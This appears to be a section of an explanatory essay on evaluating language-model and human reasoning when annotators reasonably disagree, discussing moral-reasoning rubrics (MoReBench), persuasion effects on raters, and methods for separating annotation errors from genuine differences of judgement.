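If White is right, two models that reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence can't both deserve full marks, however good their arguments sound. Defenders of uniqueness can still explain why some disagreements seem reasonable. *A new argument for uniqueness about evidential support* mentions three explanations: one person may have evidence the other lacks, the evidence may support an imprecise attitude that includes both opinions, or one person may have made a mistake. Differences in evidence are common in annotation because people bring different background knowledge to a text.

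If the permissivists are right, evaluators shouldn't mark a model down for its conclusion alone. They should check whether the conclusion follows from the evidence by a reasonable standard, and whether the model applies that standard consistently. If its reasoning treats visitor numbers as necessary evidence for a museum but not for a zoo, it would need to include a reason for the difference.

The dispute matters less when people agree on the conclusion. Uniqueness allows many routes to the same belief, just as a theorem can have several proofs, so White could accept both explanations of the summer example. Schoenfield suggests in *What Is at Stake in the Permissivism Debate?* that on some views the dispute is almost entirely about words.

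### Scoring considerations instead of verdicts

Evaluators can apply this view by using a rubric, which lists what good reasoning should cover and leaves the verdict open. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used rubrics to score reasoning about 1,000 moral dilemmas. In some, a person wants advice, such as whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend cooked as a kindness. In others, an AI system has to decide how to act, such as whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

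Fifty-three people with qualifications or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote the rubrics. Each rubric has at least 20 criteria, weighted from −3 for a critical flaw to +3 for something critically important. A second expert reviewed every rubric and could add or change criteria before the research team checked it. Together, the rubrics contain 23,018 criteria in five dimensions. The last column of the table shows the average share of criteria that 14 models from 2025 satisfied in their thinking traces, the reasoning a model writes before its final response.

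| Dimension | What the criteria cover | Share of criteria | Satisfied by models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying | Relevant moral considerations and assumptions | 39% | 52.7% |
| Clear process | Systematic, well-supported reasoning | 13% | 53.6% |
| Logical process | How the considerations bear on each other | 24% | 47.9% |
| Helpful outcome | The available actions and their implications | 16% | 50.1% |
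| Harmless outcome | Avoiding illegal or harmful advice | 8% | 81.1% |

(Chiu and colleagues also give lower averages in their text, such as 41.5% for logical process, but the averages in the table match their results for individual models.)

A response satisfies a positive criterion by doing what it describes and a negative one by avoiding it. As Chiu and colleagues describe it, the overall score works like this, with the signs of the weights ignored:

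score = 100 × weight of satisfied criteria / weight of all criteria

Suppose a rubric has three criteria, worth +3, +2 and −3. A response that meets the first, misses the second and avoids the flaw described in the third scores 100 × (3 + 3) / 8 = 75.

An LLM judge decides which criteria a response satisfies. When two experts did this independently for responses to 100 dilemmas, their kappa was 0.75, so people can evidently agree fairly well on whether a response mentions a consideration. They may still disagree about whether the response should mention it.

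Chiu and colleagues also tested whether the rubrics favour one verdict. Experts wrote high-quality arguments of about 500 words for one side of each of 30 dilemmas, and other experts wrote equally careful arguments for the other side. The average scores were 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The rubrics therefore seem neutral on average, although individual rubrics could favour opposite verdicts and cancel each other out.

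These scores also show that good human reasoning falls well short of full marks. If the scale runs from 0 to 1, the experts satisfied a little over half of the weighted criteria. The formula printed in the paper runs from −1 to 1, and on that scale the same scores would mean they satisfied about 77%.

In each of the five model families, a small or mid-sized model scored highest. Chiu and colleagues suggest this is because smaller models write out more of their reasoning and so have more chances to satisfy a criterion. Once they corrected for length, the largest model came first in four of the five families. Scores had almost no relationship with results on tests of mathematics, coding and general reasoning.

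For a separate set of 150 scenarios, the experts wrote rubrics that each followed one ethical theory. The models averaged 65.9% on Kantian ethics, which centres on duties, and 64.8% on utilitarianism, which judges actions by their effects on overall happiness. They did worse on Aristotelian virtue ethics (58.0%) and on contractarianism (56.7%), which grounds morality in agreements that self-interested people would make. A model may therefore look less competent when its evaluator prefers a theory that the model handles less well.

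### Whether the rubrics are too narrow

A rubric that doesn't require a particular verdict can still limit which reasons earn credit. A response gets no credit for a good reason that neither expert thought of, and loses marks for omitting one of theirs. A short argument built on one decisive reason may be defensible but score badly.

Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that the rubrics make models look worse than they are. They gave 13 models the experts' task of writing rubrics, using the benchmark's 500 public dilemmas.

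They first checked how much of the experts' content seven models could produce in rubrics for 100 of the dilemmas. An LLM judge decided whether the main point of each expert criterion appeared in a model's rubric. The rubrics of three leading models covered 84% to 89% of the experts' content, but their ordinary responses to the same dilemmas scored only 68 to 72. The rubrics of four small models covered 81% to 86%, and their responses scored 54 to 58. The models could apparently produce many considerations that their responses left out.

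The check may have been lenient, though. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, covered more of the experts' content than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Zhu and Lazar also compared the rubrics for all 500 dilemmas using a numerical measure of text similarity, and found that 46.5% of the experts' points had no close match in the models' rubrics. The measure can miss points that have the same meaning but different wording, so the real agreement probably lies between the two results.

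The models' rubrics also included points that the experts had left out. In one dilemma, a music journalist must decide whether to write a tribute to a favourite band after credible allegations against its singer. Only GPT-5.4's rubric included the journalist's possible bias as a fan and the option of consulting an editor. The points that another journalist might write the article anyway and that the other band members may be blameless appeared only in the expert rubric. All four points seem defensible, so neither rubric is a complete list of what a good answer could mention.

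Across 100 dilemmas and 11 models, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 points that appeared only in a model's rubric and 2,542 that appeared only in the expert's, a ratio of 2.26. Many of the models' extra points were about practical wisdom or framing, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion, and Zhu and Lazar accept that some of these may not be moral considerations. Without that category, the ratio falls to about 1.6. GPT-5.4, which had the highest ratio, also wrote much longer rubrics than the experts.

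The last part of the study concerned the wording of the criteria. Experts had been instructed to write criteria that most good responses would meet, whichever line of argument they took. GPT-5.4 checked all 11,450 public criteria for this and proposed more general versions of those that failed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. The two models rewrote 44% of the criteria. For example, one expert's criterion required the response to say that ignoring a therapist's advice could set a bad precedent. The new version required it to address the importance of the therapist's recommendation and the user's reasons for hesitating. The 13 models' average score rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

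This weakens the original conclusion that models reason poorly about morality, but it doesn't show that they reason well. A more general criterion is usually easier to satisfy, so scores would rise even if the experts' versions had been reasonable. The new rubrics also hardly distinguish between models, with Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scoring 89.0 and GPT-5.4 scoring 89.9. Language models judged which criteria were too narrow, and they may be biased toward criteria written the way they write them. Three different models found that the experts' criteria met the requirement least often, but they could share the same bias.

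Zhu and Lazar say that without a human comparison, nobody can tell whether a score of about 60 is good or bad. The experts' arguments in Chiu and colleagues' neutrality test provide only a rough comparison, because the experts wrote just 500 words or so on each of 30 dilemmas. Still, those arguments scored far below full marks, whichever scale applies to them, so an average of 70.9 is poor evidence that models fall far short of people.

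Covering the right considerations is also only part of reasoning well, because a response could mention every point on a rubric and still combine them badly. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that rubrics can't properly test whether a recommendation follows from the considerations before it.

### Asking whether a rationale is good enough

Evaluators can ask a competent person to judge each rationale as a whole, without using a list. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) did this in *Legal experts disagree with rationale extraction techniques*, with ten cases in which the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. Five concerned the right to a fair trial and five the right to private and family life.

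One legal expert, Expert A, read the facts of each case and selected the passages that supported a violation. Two algorithms, MaRC and ISR, extracted the text that had most influenced a model's prediction. A second expert, Expert B, then read each set of extracts without the rest of the case and judged whether it supported finding a violation and whether it was sufficient for that finding. Unlike a plausibility score, this evaluation didn't require the algorithms' extracts to match Expert A's.

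ISR's extracts failed both tests in nine of the ten cases, and MaRC's failed both in seven. Namazov and colleagues describe Expert A's extracts as "far more sufficient" but give no count in the main text. Expert A mostly chose whole paragraphs or long uninterrupted passages. The algorithms often produced fragments such as "stated that, based", or cut off a key fact halfway.

MaRC nevertheless had the best results on both tests of faithfulness. Its extracts appear to show fairly well which text the model relied on, although a lawyer could make little sense of them. Namazov and colleagues conclude that the model's reasons were inadequate. But the algorithms may be partly at fault, because they could have broken up useful passages when extracting them.

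Ten cases are too few for precise estimates. If MaRC fails in seven of ten, its true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 90%. The difference between the algorithms could easily be due to chance. The results also depend on how much evidence Expert B required. Because the court had found a violation in every case, the study can't show whether Expert B would have rejected a well-written rationale for the wrong outcome.

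In earlier practice rounds, several experts judged whether each extract from five cases supported the outcome. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.73 for MaRC's extracts and 0.53 for ISR's. Both are well above the kappa of 0.24 for the two human rights lawyers' highlights in the earlier study, so lawyers may agree more easily about whether a given rationale supports the outcome than about which rationale to choose. But most of these extracts were plainly inadequate, and experts might agree less about better ones.

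### When the argument changes the judgement

A more serious problem for this view is that reading an argument can change people's standards for judging it. Annotators who are persuaded by a model's rationale may call its reasoning valid, even though they would have rejected the conclusion before reading it.

Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, measured how far arguments written by a language model change people's judgements about everyday situations. They used the correct answer and one wrong answer from each of 100 multiple-choice questions, half about social situations and half about general common sense. GPT-4o wrote an argument for and an argument against every answer. One question was where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. For the answer "bedroom", the supporting argument was that a bedroom is quiet and private, and the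 opposing argument was that many people share a bedroom.

People rated how plausible each answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). They saw the answer alone, with the supporting argument, with the opposing argument, or with both arguments. Each answer received five ratings in each of these four conditions.

| | Social, correct | Social, wrong | General, correct | General, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
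| Average rating with no argument | 4.11 | 2.34 | 4.35 | 2.41 |
| Change with supporting argument | −0.26 | +0.47 | −0.44 | +0.45 |
| Change with opposing argument | −1.39 | −0.49 | −1.08 | −0.45 |
| Change with both | −0.75 | +0.05 | −0.65 | −0.17 |

Supporting arguments made wrong answers seem more plausible and correct answers slightly less so. Palta and colleagues suggest that people became suspicious when a model argued for something obvious, but they did not test this explanation. People still rated correct answers higher on average when each answer had a supporting argument, but the gap between correct and wrong answers fell from 1.77 to 1.03 points on the social questions and from 1.94 to 1.05 on the general ones.

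The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, so differences between the two groups of raters could account for some of these changes. Palta and colleagues collected the ratings for both supporting and opposing arguments themselves, so differences between raters are less likely to explain the gap between those ratings. Depending on the kind of question and answer, people rated the same answer 0.6 to 1.1 points higher after a supporting argument than after an opposing one.

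It is sometimes reasonable to be persuaded. A rater who hadn't considered that some people share a bedroom, for example, was right to reconsider. But the arguments contained no new evidence about the person in the question, and the same model could argue convincingly for either side. If an evaluator shows people only the model's own argument, they could therefore accept its reasoning whichever conclusion it reached. The evidence for this is indirect, because the participants rated answers rather than the validity of the arguments. They were also online workers in the United States, and specialists might be harder to persuade in their own field.

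In *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025) studied people's choices between pairs of model responses to reasoning questions. Most of the pairs came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Three language models scored each response on 12 qualities, and three of the researchers scored a sample. The team then trained a program to predict people's choices from these scores and estimated how much each quality contributed to its predictions.

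Correctness, completeness and plausibility best predicted people's choices. Li and colleagues use "plausibility" to mean whether a rationale "sounds right", regardless of its truth. The order of the predictors varied with who did the scoring. On one of the two datasets, plausibility was the strongest predictor when GPT-4o did the scoring but was not among the top five when the researchers did.

These results show why preference is a poor substitute for validity. People could prefer a rationale that sounds right but contains a subtle error over a correct one that is harder to follow. However, the results don't show that people generally prefer convincing rationales to correct ones. Correct reasoning usually sounds right, so the analysis can't fully separate the two qualities, and it can't establish why anyone chose a particular rationale.

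### Judging before reading

One remedy is to have reviewers record their own conclusion and the considerations they think matter before they see the model's rationale. After reading it, they could identify the exact step they reject or the point that changed their mind. An evaluator could then compare each person's judgements before and after to see how much the rationale changed them. Palta and colleagues' experiment doesn't show how well this would work, because it didn't follow the same people from a first judgement to a second.

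Rubrics offer similar protection. The experts in MoReBench wrote their criteria without seeing a model's response, so an eloquent response couldn't influence the criteria. But criteria set in advance will miss valid arguments that their writers didn't foresee, which is the narrowness that Zhu and Lazar criticise. Reviewers who instead judge an argument after reading it may accept a bad one. Evaluators could combine the two methods by letting reviewers add a criterion after reading a response, as long as someone who hasn't read it agrees that the criterion is reasonable.

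Showing people both sides helps less than one might expect. Palta and colleagues found that participants who saw both arguments still rated correct answers 0.65 to 0.75 points lower than people who saw no argument. When an answer is clearly right, an opposing argument of equal length and fluency can make the question look more open than it is.

LLM judges have the same problem. Palta and colleagues gave the same items to 17 language models, and supporting arguments raised the models' ratings of wrong answers by 0.8 to 1.0 points on average, about twice as much as they raised people's ratings. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current judges may be harder to persuade.

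Evaluators could also have people judge both the model's explanations and one another's, as Weber-Genzel and colleagues did for sentence pairs. If reviewers accept the model's explanations far more often than other people's, evaluators should check whether the reasoning is better or only the writing.

### Who decides what is defensible

All of these methods depend on someone deciding who is competent. In MoReBench, 64% of the experts had a doctorate and 74% were men. About 83% came from the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada. Having a second expert review each rubric helps catch one person's oversights, but is much less likely to catch assumptions that most of the group share. The five ethical theories in the separate test all come from Western philosophy, so it has no rubric for a model that reasons well from Confucian or Buddhist ethics.

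Moral philosophers are also a debatable choice of judges. They know how to spot a weak argument, but a nurse or a patient may know more about what matters in a hospital. The best choice may depend on what the evaluator wants to learn. Philosophers seem reasonable judges of whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but they have a weaker claim to decide which considerations a patient should care about most.

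Some criteria favour one side of an unresolved dispute. One of MoReBench's five dimensions requires responses to avoid illegal advice, although many people believe that breaking an unjust law can be right. In a dilemma about whether an AI system should leave technical hints for its developers, the expert's rubric favoured responses that do not imply that the system has feelings or desires. Philosophers disagree about whether AI systems could have such states, so a model could lose marks for a position that some competent people would defend.

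Zhu and Lazar propose that models write rubrics under human supervision, and they expect this to produce more consistent and varied criteria. The rubrics could include considerations that a small group of experts would miss. But models would then help set the standard for judging models, and the human supervisors would face the same questions about who chose them and why.

Publishing the criteria lets people dispute them one at a time, an advantage that Röttger and colleagues also saw in written guidelines for hate speech. But developers can also train their models to satisfy a published rubric. Chiu and colleagues therefore planned to keep 500 of the 1,000 dilemmas private, so outsiders can challenge only about half of the criteria.

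## How to tell a real difference of judgement from a mistake

Whatever human standard an evaluator chooses, some of the judgements behind it will be mistakes. An evaluator who believes in one right answer needs to know which annotator went wrong, and one who wants to keep annotators' differing judgements needs to exclude the careless ones.

A label is an annotation error if the annotator gave it for an invalid reason, such as inattention or a misread instruction, so researchers need some evidence of why annotators chose their labels.

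Some disagreements come from the task rather than from an annotator's mistake or opinion. Harvey and colleagues point out that the instructions may be ambiguous, or the item may not contain enough information to answer the question. Better instructions would help in the first case and different data in the second, but retraining the annotators would help in neither. Harvey and colleagues cite research on managers who treated all low agreement as error and refused to pay many annotators, even though the task probably caused the disagreement.

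### Asking annotators to judge their own reasons

The most direct method is to ask people for their reasons and later ask whether those reasons make sense. Weber-Genzel and colleagues did this with the 500 sentence pairs in VariErr. Four annotators labelled each pair and wrote a one-sentence explanation for every label they chose, which produced 1,933 explanations. At least a month later, the same four annotators read all the explanations for each pair, including their own, with names removed, and judged whether each one made sense for its label.

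Weber-Genzel and colleagues counted a label as an error if everyone who had given it later rejected their own explanation for it. Some errors were obvious slips. One annotator called a statement about Jesuits in Asia true because "the speaker does not understand", an explanation that seems to belong to a different item. All four annotators rejected it, including the person who wrote it.

Another item is harder to classify. The first sentence is that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the statement is that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator answered "false" because the text gives the price in cents, not dollars. Two others answered "undecided" because the text gives only the lowest price. In the second round, the annotator who had answered "false" rejected that explanation, which would make the label an error, but two of the other three annotators accepted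 it, which would make the label valid.

The choice of standard makes a large difference overall:

| | Rejected by the author | Rejected by the author's peers |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations (of 1,933) | 221 (11%) | 332 (17%) |
| Labels with no accepted explanation (of 878) | 129 (15%) | 236 (27%) |

(Weber-Genzel and colleagues also write that 188 of the 500 items were "self-identified as errors". This can't refer to errors as they define them, because there were only 129. It may be the number of items with at least one explanation that its author rejected.)

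Authors and peers differed most about "undecided". Either the author or the peers rejected 153 explanations for this label, and in 92 of those cases the author still stood by it. Some of these authors may have been stubborn, but others may have needed more evidence than their peers before calling a statement true or false.

An annotator's own later judgement is a sensible test for slips, because people usually recognise a slip when they see it. It is less reliable for misconceptions, which the annotator may still hold a month later. It can also count a good label as an error if the annotator explained it badly. The annotators also saw everyone's explanations together, so some may have dropped a defensible minority view after seeing that the others disagreed.

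Real differences remained after this check. An average of 1.5 labels per item still had the support of the annotators who gave them, down from 1.76. Agreement on labels (alpha) rose from 0.35 to 0.50, and to 0.69 when counting only labels whose explanations other annotators accepted. The last increase is weak evidence of better labels, since removing what other annotators reject will almost always raise agreement. Earlier annotators had disagreed on all 500 items, so the share of errors may be different in ordinary data.

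### Finding the errors automatically

A second round of judgements takes a lot of time. Each annotator spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second. Weber-Genzel and colleagues therefore tested whether a program could find the 129 errors by ranking all 878 labels from most to least suspicious. They scored each ranking by average precision, which is higher when the real errors come earlier in the list.

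| Basis for the ranking | Average precision (%) | Errors in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 14.7 | 15 |
| GPT-3.5 | 17.6 | 21 |
| Datamaps | 22.8 | 24 |
| GPT-4 | 31.3 | 46 |
| How many of 100 crowd workers chose the label | 32.5 | 35 |
| How many of the four annotators chose the label | 40.8 | 42 |
| How many times peers accepted its explanations | 46.5 | 47 |

Datamaps trains a small model on the labels and treats the ones the model has trouble learning as possible errors. Datamaps used only the labels, whereas the two GPT models also used the explanations, so the comparison doesn't show which approach is better with the same information. The best result, 50.4%, came from ranking labels by how many of the four annotators chose them and using Datamaps to break ties.

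Counting annotators works well partly because of how the study defined an error. If each explanation had an 11% chance of being rejected by its author, independently of the others, a label with one explanation would be an error 11% of the time and a label with two only about 1% of the time. Rare labels would be classed as errors more often even if they were no worse than common ones, which is a serious problem if the purpose is to protect legitimate minority judgements.

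*EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) used the same 500 items to test four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, which are somewhat newer than GPT-4. The models wrote the explanations as well as checking them. They produced explanations for nearly all three labels on every item, so a fluent explanation from a model is poor evidence that a label is reasonable.

The models also rated their own explanations generously. Qwen2.5-72B gave its explanations an average validity score of 0.83 out of 1 when it judged each one alone, and 0.70 when it judged them alongside the other models' explanations. Discarding low-scoring explanations brought the remaining labels closer to the choices of 100 crowd workers. The match generally improved as Zuo and colleagues raised the cutoff to about 0.8, but got worse above that, probably because stricter cutoffs also removed valid explanations.

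Zuo and colleagues report that removing the errors LLMs found improved a model's training more than removing those that people found. They again measured success by how well the model predicted the crowd's labels, so the measure would favour keeping a misreading that was common in the crowd. The LLMs date from 2024, so the results provide little evidence of how well the strongest current models would separate mistakes from differences of judgement.

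### Asking the same person twice

Another method is to give annotators the same item again without showing them their earlier answer. Researchers call the consistency of these answers test-retest reliability. An annotator who requires visitor numbers before accepting that a museum exhibit attracts thousands of people should still require them next month, but one who clicked the wrong button probably won't repeat the mistake.

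Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023, revised 2025), in *Consistency is Key*, combine this measure with agreement between people:

| | People disagree with each other | People agree with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Each person is stable | Different points of view on a subjective question | A straightforward item and good data |
| Individuals change their answers | An ambiguous or difficult item, or careless work | Errors that people share, or values that changed over time |

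Few cases should fall in the bottom right cell, because people who answer inconsistently will rarely agree except by chance. An exception is when a public event changes many people's views between the two rounds.

The top left cell is the most useful to a perspectivist, but it can also contain mistakes. Stability rules out a passing lapse but doesn't show that the reason behind an answer is valid. An annotator who misread the instructions at the start may repeat the misreading every time. An annotator may also overuse a label out of habit, like the simulated annotator whose bias a neural network learned.

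Researchers rarely collect this evidence. When Harvey and colleagues asked researchers about the practice, one replied, "I don't know that that's ever been done." Abercrombie and colleagues searched more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of language-processing research and found only 56 that reported this evidence, over half of them about machine translation.

Abercrombie and colleagues then ran their own test, in which sixteen crowd workers judged 200 items from four tasks and judged them again two weeks later. The researchers had chosen items on which earlier annotators had disagreed.

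| Task | Agreement with oneself | Agreement with other people | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 74.4% | 68.3% | 6.1 |
| Sentiment | 69.2% | 63.6% | 5.6 |
| Natural language inference | 72.6% | 58.6% | 14.0 |
| Whether a word refers to something | 80.5% | 76.2% | 4.3 |
| All tasks | 74.2% | 66.7% | 7.5 |

If everyone's answers to a question were random draws from the same distribution, people would agree with themselves only as often as with others. The extra 7.5 points of self-agreement are therefore a rough sign of lasting differences between people, though some of the gap may come from people remembering their earlier answers. The gap was largest on natural language inference, which many researchers consider more objective than judging offensive language.

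The same experiment did not confirm the table. Two researchers labelled items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but these labels had no clear relationship with the agreement scores. The labels themselves may be the problem, because the two researchers had low agreement on them, with a kappa between 0.02 and 0.47 depending on the task. Sixteen annotators are also too few to place individual items in the table with much confidence.

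### Memory, changed minds and the order of items

The right interval between the two rounds is hard to choose, because people may repeat an answer from memory if it is too short and may have changed their minds for good reasons if it is too long. Abercrombie and colleagues found two earlier studies of this question, and in both, consistency fell as the interval grew. Most of the 56 papers that reported test-retest reliability either repeated items in the same session or didn't give enough information to work out the interval.

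In Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025), *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, three annotators rated 1,000 texts from 0 (fully objective) to 100 (fully subjective). Four months later, two of them rated 250 of the texts again, including 220 on which the original ratings had been furthest apart. Surprisingly, the two annotators' new ratings correlated more strongly with each other (0.68) than with their own earlier ratings (0.58 and 0.42).

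Choosing texts with extreme disagreement makes this result likely even if neither annotator's views changed, so it doesn't establish that they had moved towards a shared understanding of subjectivity. A lapse of attention in the first round made a text more likely to be selected and was unlikely to recur in the second. This would raise agreement between the annotators in the second round and lower their agreement with their own first ratings. The new correlation was also close to the 0.63 that the same two people had originally reached over all 1,000 texts, which suggests that much of the extreme disagreement was temporary.

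The annotators recognised some of the texts but told Gailit and colleagues that they didn't remember their earlier ratings. One thought the order of the texts had affected their ratings, because after several subjective texts in a row they had started looking for signs of objectivity and so may have rated the next text lower. Such a change is neither a considered opinion nor carelessness, and researchers can detect it only if they record the order in which people saw the items.

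People may also be more consistent on one part of a judgement than another. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled the function of each, such as "disruption" or "return", three times over several months. The expert put the boundaries in similar places (kappa between 0.47 and 0.73) but often changed the labels (0.17 to 0.29), despite having designed the labelling scheme. The study had only one expert, so it only illustrates the possibility. A useful next study would check whether people who highlight the same words twice also explain them the same way.

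Language models can be much more consistent than this. In Gailit and colleagues' study, three sets of ratings from GPT-5 correlated with each other at about 0.98. But the model tended to rate news stories as subjective when they quoted someone's opinion, apparently treating the quotation as the reporter's view. People usually didn't. An LLM judge can therefore be consistent while making the same questionable judgement every time.

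### Splitting the variation into parts

With enough judgements, researchers can estimate how much of the variation comes from the items and how much from the annotators. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, adapt a method that survey researchers and psychologists use for this. In simplified form:

judgement = item + annotator + interaction + residual

The item part affects everyone and includes how hard the item is. The annotator part is a habit that a person brings to every item, such as strictness. The interaction is a person's lasting view of a particular item, beyond their general habits. The residual is anything, such as the effect of tiredness or distraction, that would change if the same person judged the item again.

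Suppose people rate how likely it is that thousands of visitors see the museum exhibit, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the average is 60. One annotator usually rates things 10 points lower than others do. She once worked in a museum, which raises her rating of this item by 15, and she is tired today, which lowers it by 5. Her rating is 60 − 10 + 15 − 5 = 60, the same as the average, although she reached it differently from most people.

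The interaction is the part that best fits a real difference of judgement about an item, but it can't be distinguished from the residual when everyone judges each item only once. If the annotator had rated the exhibit 75, nobody could tell from that rating alone whether it was her considered view or a slip. Repeating the question can separate the two, so this method works best with test-retest data.

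Chew and colleagues applied their approach to the second round of VariErr, in which people accepted or rejected their own and each other's explanations. The model estimates the log-odds of acceptance, a scale on which effects can be added. A model of this kind fixes the residual variance at about 3.29, so one can calculate each part's share of the total variance.

| Source of variation | Variance | Share of total |
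|---|---|---|
| The judge, such as how strict they are | 1.16 | 21% |
| The item | 0.94 | 17% |
| The pairing of a particular author with a particular judge | 0.23 | 4% |
| The author of the explanation | 0.02 | less than 1% |
| Residual | 3.29 | 58% |

A typical judge accepted a typical explanation about 91% of the time. A judge one standard deviation stricter would accept it about 77% of the time, and a judge one standard deviation more lenient would accept it about 97% of the time. The judges therefore differed substantially, but a lenient judge may have been either open-minded or inattentive.

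Chew and colleagues conclude that the data fit individual standards better than a single shared truth. The figures only partly support this. By their own criterion, the author and pairing variances should be much larger than the item variance if people have individual standards, but they are much smaller. The differences in strictness do suggest lasting differences between people, but with only four annotators, one unusually strict or lenient person could greatly affect the estimate.

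The pairing variance is also hard to interpret. It might show that some people understand each other's reasoning better, but each annotator also judged their own explanations, so some of the variance may come from people favouring their own work. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that two annotators might agree because they share a shortcut, such as paying too much attention to words that appear in both sentences. The model has no separate term for a judge's view of a particular item, so the residual mixes any such views with noise.

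The results also depend on what counts as an error. When Chew and colleagues defined an error as a departure from the consensus label, errors varied more across items than across annotators (variances of 0.55 and 0.09). When they defined it as a label whose explanation the annotator later rejected, the item variance was almost zero and the annotator variance was 1.41. Some annotators were evidently much more willing than others to reject their own explanations, so the share of errors in VariErr may depend heavily on how self-critical its four annotators were.

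### Separating groups from careless annotators

Most datasets contain neither explanations nor repeated judgements. If a dataset records who the annotators are, researchers can instead look for differences that a whole group shares. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) does this with a statistical model that also estimates how careful each annotator is.

NUTMEG allows each group of annotators its own true label for an item, whereas Dawid and Skene's method assumes one true label per item. It assumes that annotators either give their group's label or answer carelessly, and it estimates how often each person answers carelessly. Suppose three people from group A call a post inoffensive and two from group B call it offensive, and the same split occurs on many posts. Because the members of group B consistently agree with each other, NUTMEG can treat "offensive" as their group's real judgement.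 An annotator who often disagrees with both groups will look careless.

Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on simulated data, where they knew the true labels. They created 150 annotators, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority, and gave each item five annotations. As they increased the share of items on which the groups truly differed, older methods became less accurate at estimating the minority's labels. NUTMEG remained accurate for both groups, although less so for the minority. Its estimates of how careful each annotator was correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a similar method that assumes each item has one true label.

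The simulation favours NUTMEG because the simulated annotators behave as the model assumes, with everyone in a group holding the same view. It still shows roughly how much data the method needs. When a group made up 30% of the annotators, five annotations per item were enough to recover 92% of its labels. Recovery was lower for a group that made up 10%, even with 15 annotations per item, because many items still had few or no annotators from that group.

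On real data, Ivey and colleagues grouped people by gender, age, race or education, then trained models on the labels that NUTMEG inferred. This improved predictions of how each group would rate the politeness of a text, but made no significant difference for offensiveness. They suggest that offensiveness ratings in this data didn't vary systematically between the groups.

NUTMEG depends on having the right groups. If annotators differ because some require more evidence than others, grouping them by age won't reveal this, and NUTMEG may treat a thoughtful minority within each age group as careless. Ivey and colleagues suggest that researchers could instead group people by how they label items, but they did not test this. People who misread the instructions in the same way might then form their own group, and NUTMEG would preserve their mistake as that group's true label. NUTMEG also does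 not protect an annotator who has a good reason that nobody else in their group shares.

### Guessing the reasons afterwards

Researchers can also read the disputed items and try to work out why people disagreed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Diverging Preferences* with two datasets in which people compared pairs of chatbot responses. Annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of the examples in one dataset and 24% in the other, or about 31% overall. These figures leave out cases where everyone had at most a slight preference.

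Three of the researchers then looked for causes in 50 disputed examples from each dataset. An example could have more than one cause.

| Possible cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| One response is longer or more detailed | 38% | 44% |
| The responses have different formats | 20% | 32% |
| The request is unclear | 20% | 22% |
| A response contains an error | 14% | 24% |

In one example, a user told the chatbot to pretend to be a database server. One response described the server in the first person, and the other displayed the prompt where a user would type a command. Both are reasonable interpretations of the request, so an annotator who prefers one isn't necessarily making a mistake.

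Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, not annotators' errors. Later work has cited the study as finding that less than a quarter of the disagreement is purely annotation error, but the study didn't measure that. The errors in the table are faults in the chatbots' responses, such as false statements. Annotators may have missed such a fault by mistake, or they may have noticed it and had a real difference of judgement about how much it mattered.

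The study also can't show how many people answered carelessly, because the researchers inferred the causes of disagreement without asking the annotators. Two responses nearly always differ in length or format, so an observer can find a sensible reason for almost any choice, including a random one. The researchers agreed moderately with each other on the causes (kappa of 0.59 and 0.58). The study provides good evidence that reasonable people could disagree about many of these examples, but much weaker evidence that the annotators disagreed for the reasons the researchers inferred.

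Researchers who reviewed disputed web pages in search evaluation had the same difficulty, although they at least had the crowd workers' quotations to consult.

### When agreement rises but judgement may not improve

Organisers who want fewer mistakes may show annotators an AI system's suggested answer and let them correct it. Agreement can then rise because the annotators all started from the same suggestion, so a rise doesn't by itself show that the suggestions removed errors.

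Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, tested this with 18 people who divided video clips into events and labelled each event, including whether it was normal or abnormal. Each person annotated five clips from scratch and five with a model's suggestions, which they could edit. The suggestions reduced the average time per clip by 23%.

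| | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between annotators | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Match with the combined human annotation | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Variation in where events end | 2.10 | 1.21 |
| Variation in the labels for events | 1.18 | 1.17 |

(The first two rows use adjusted mutual information, which is 1 when two annotations divide a clip in the same way and about 0 when they match only by chance.)

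Annotators agreed more with each other but came hardly any closer to the combined annotation. They mostly became more consistent about where to put the boundaries between events, while their labels varied about as much as before. If people had previously placed the same boundary a second apart for no particular reason, removing that variation lost little useful information.

The annotators left only 24% of the suggested segments unchanged, so they didn't simply accept what they were shown. But someone who moves a suggested boundary by a second may still have been influenced by the suggestion, and might not have marked an event there without it.

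The combined annotation can't show whether anyone's judgement improved. It came from the same six people whose annotations Gutiérrez and colleagues compared with it, so each person was partly compared with themselves, and it was never meant to be the correct answer. A better test would have some people annotate the clips independently first, then see the suggestions and explain any changes. Researchers could then check whether a suggestion had helped the annotator notice something they had missed, or had only led them to give up a reasonable judgement.

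## How to score a model against people who disagree

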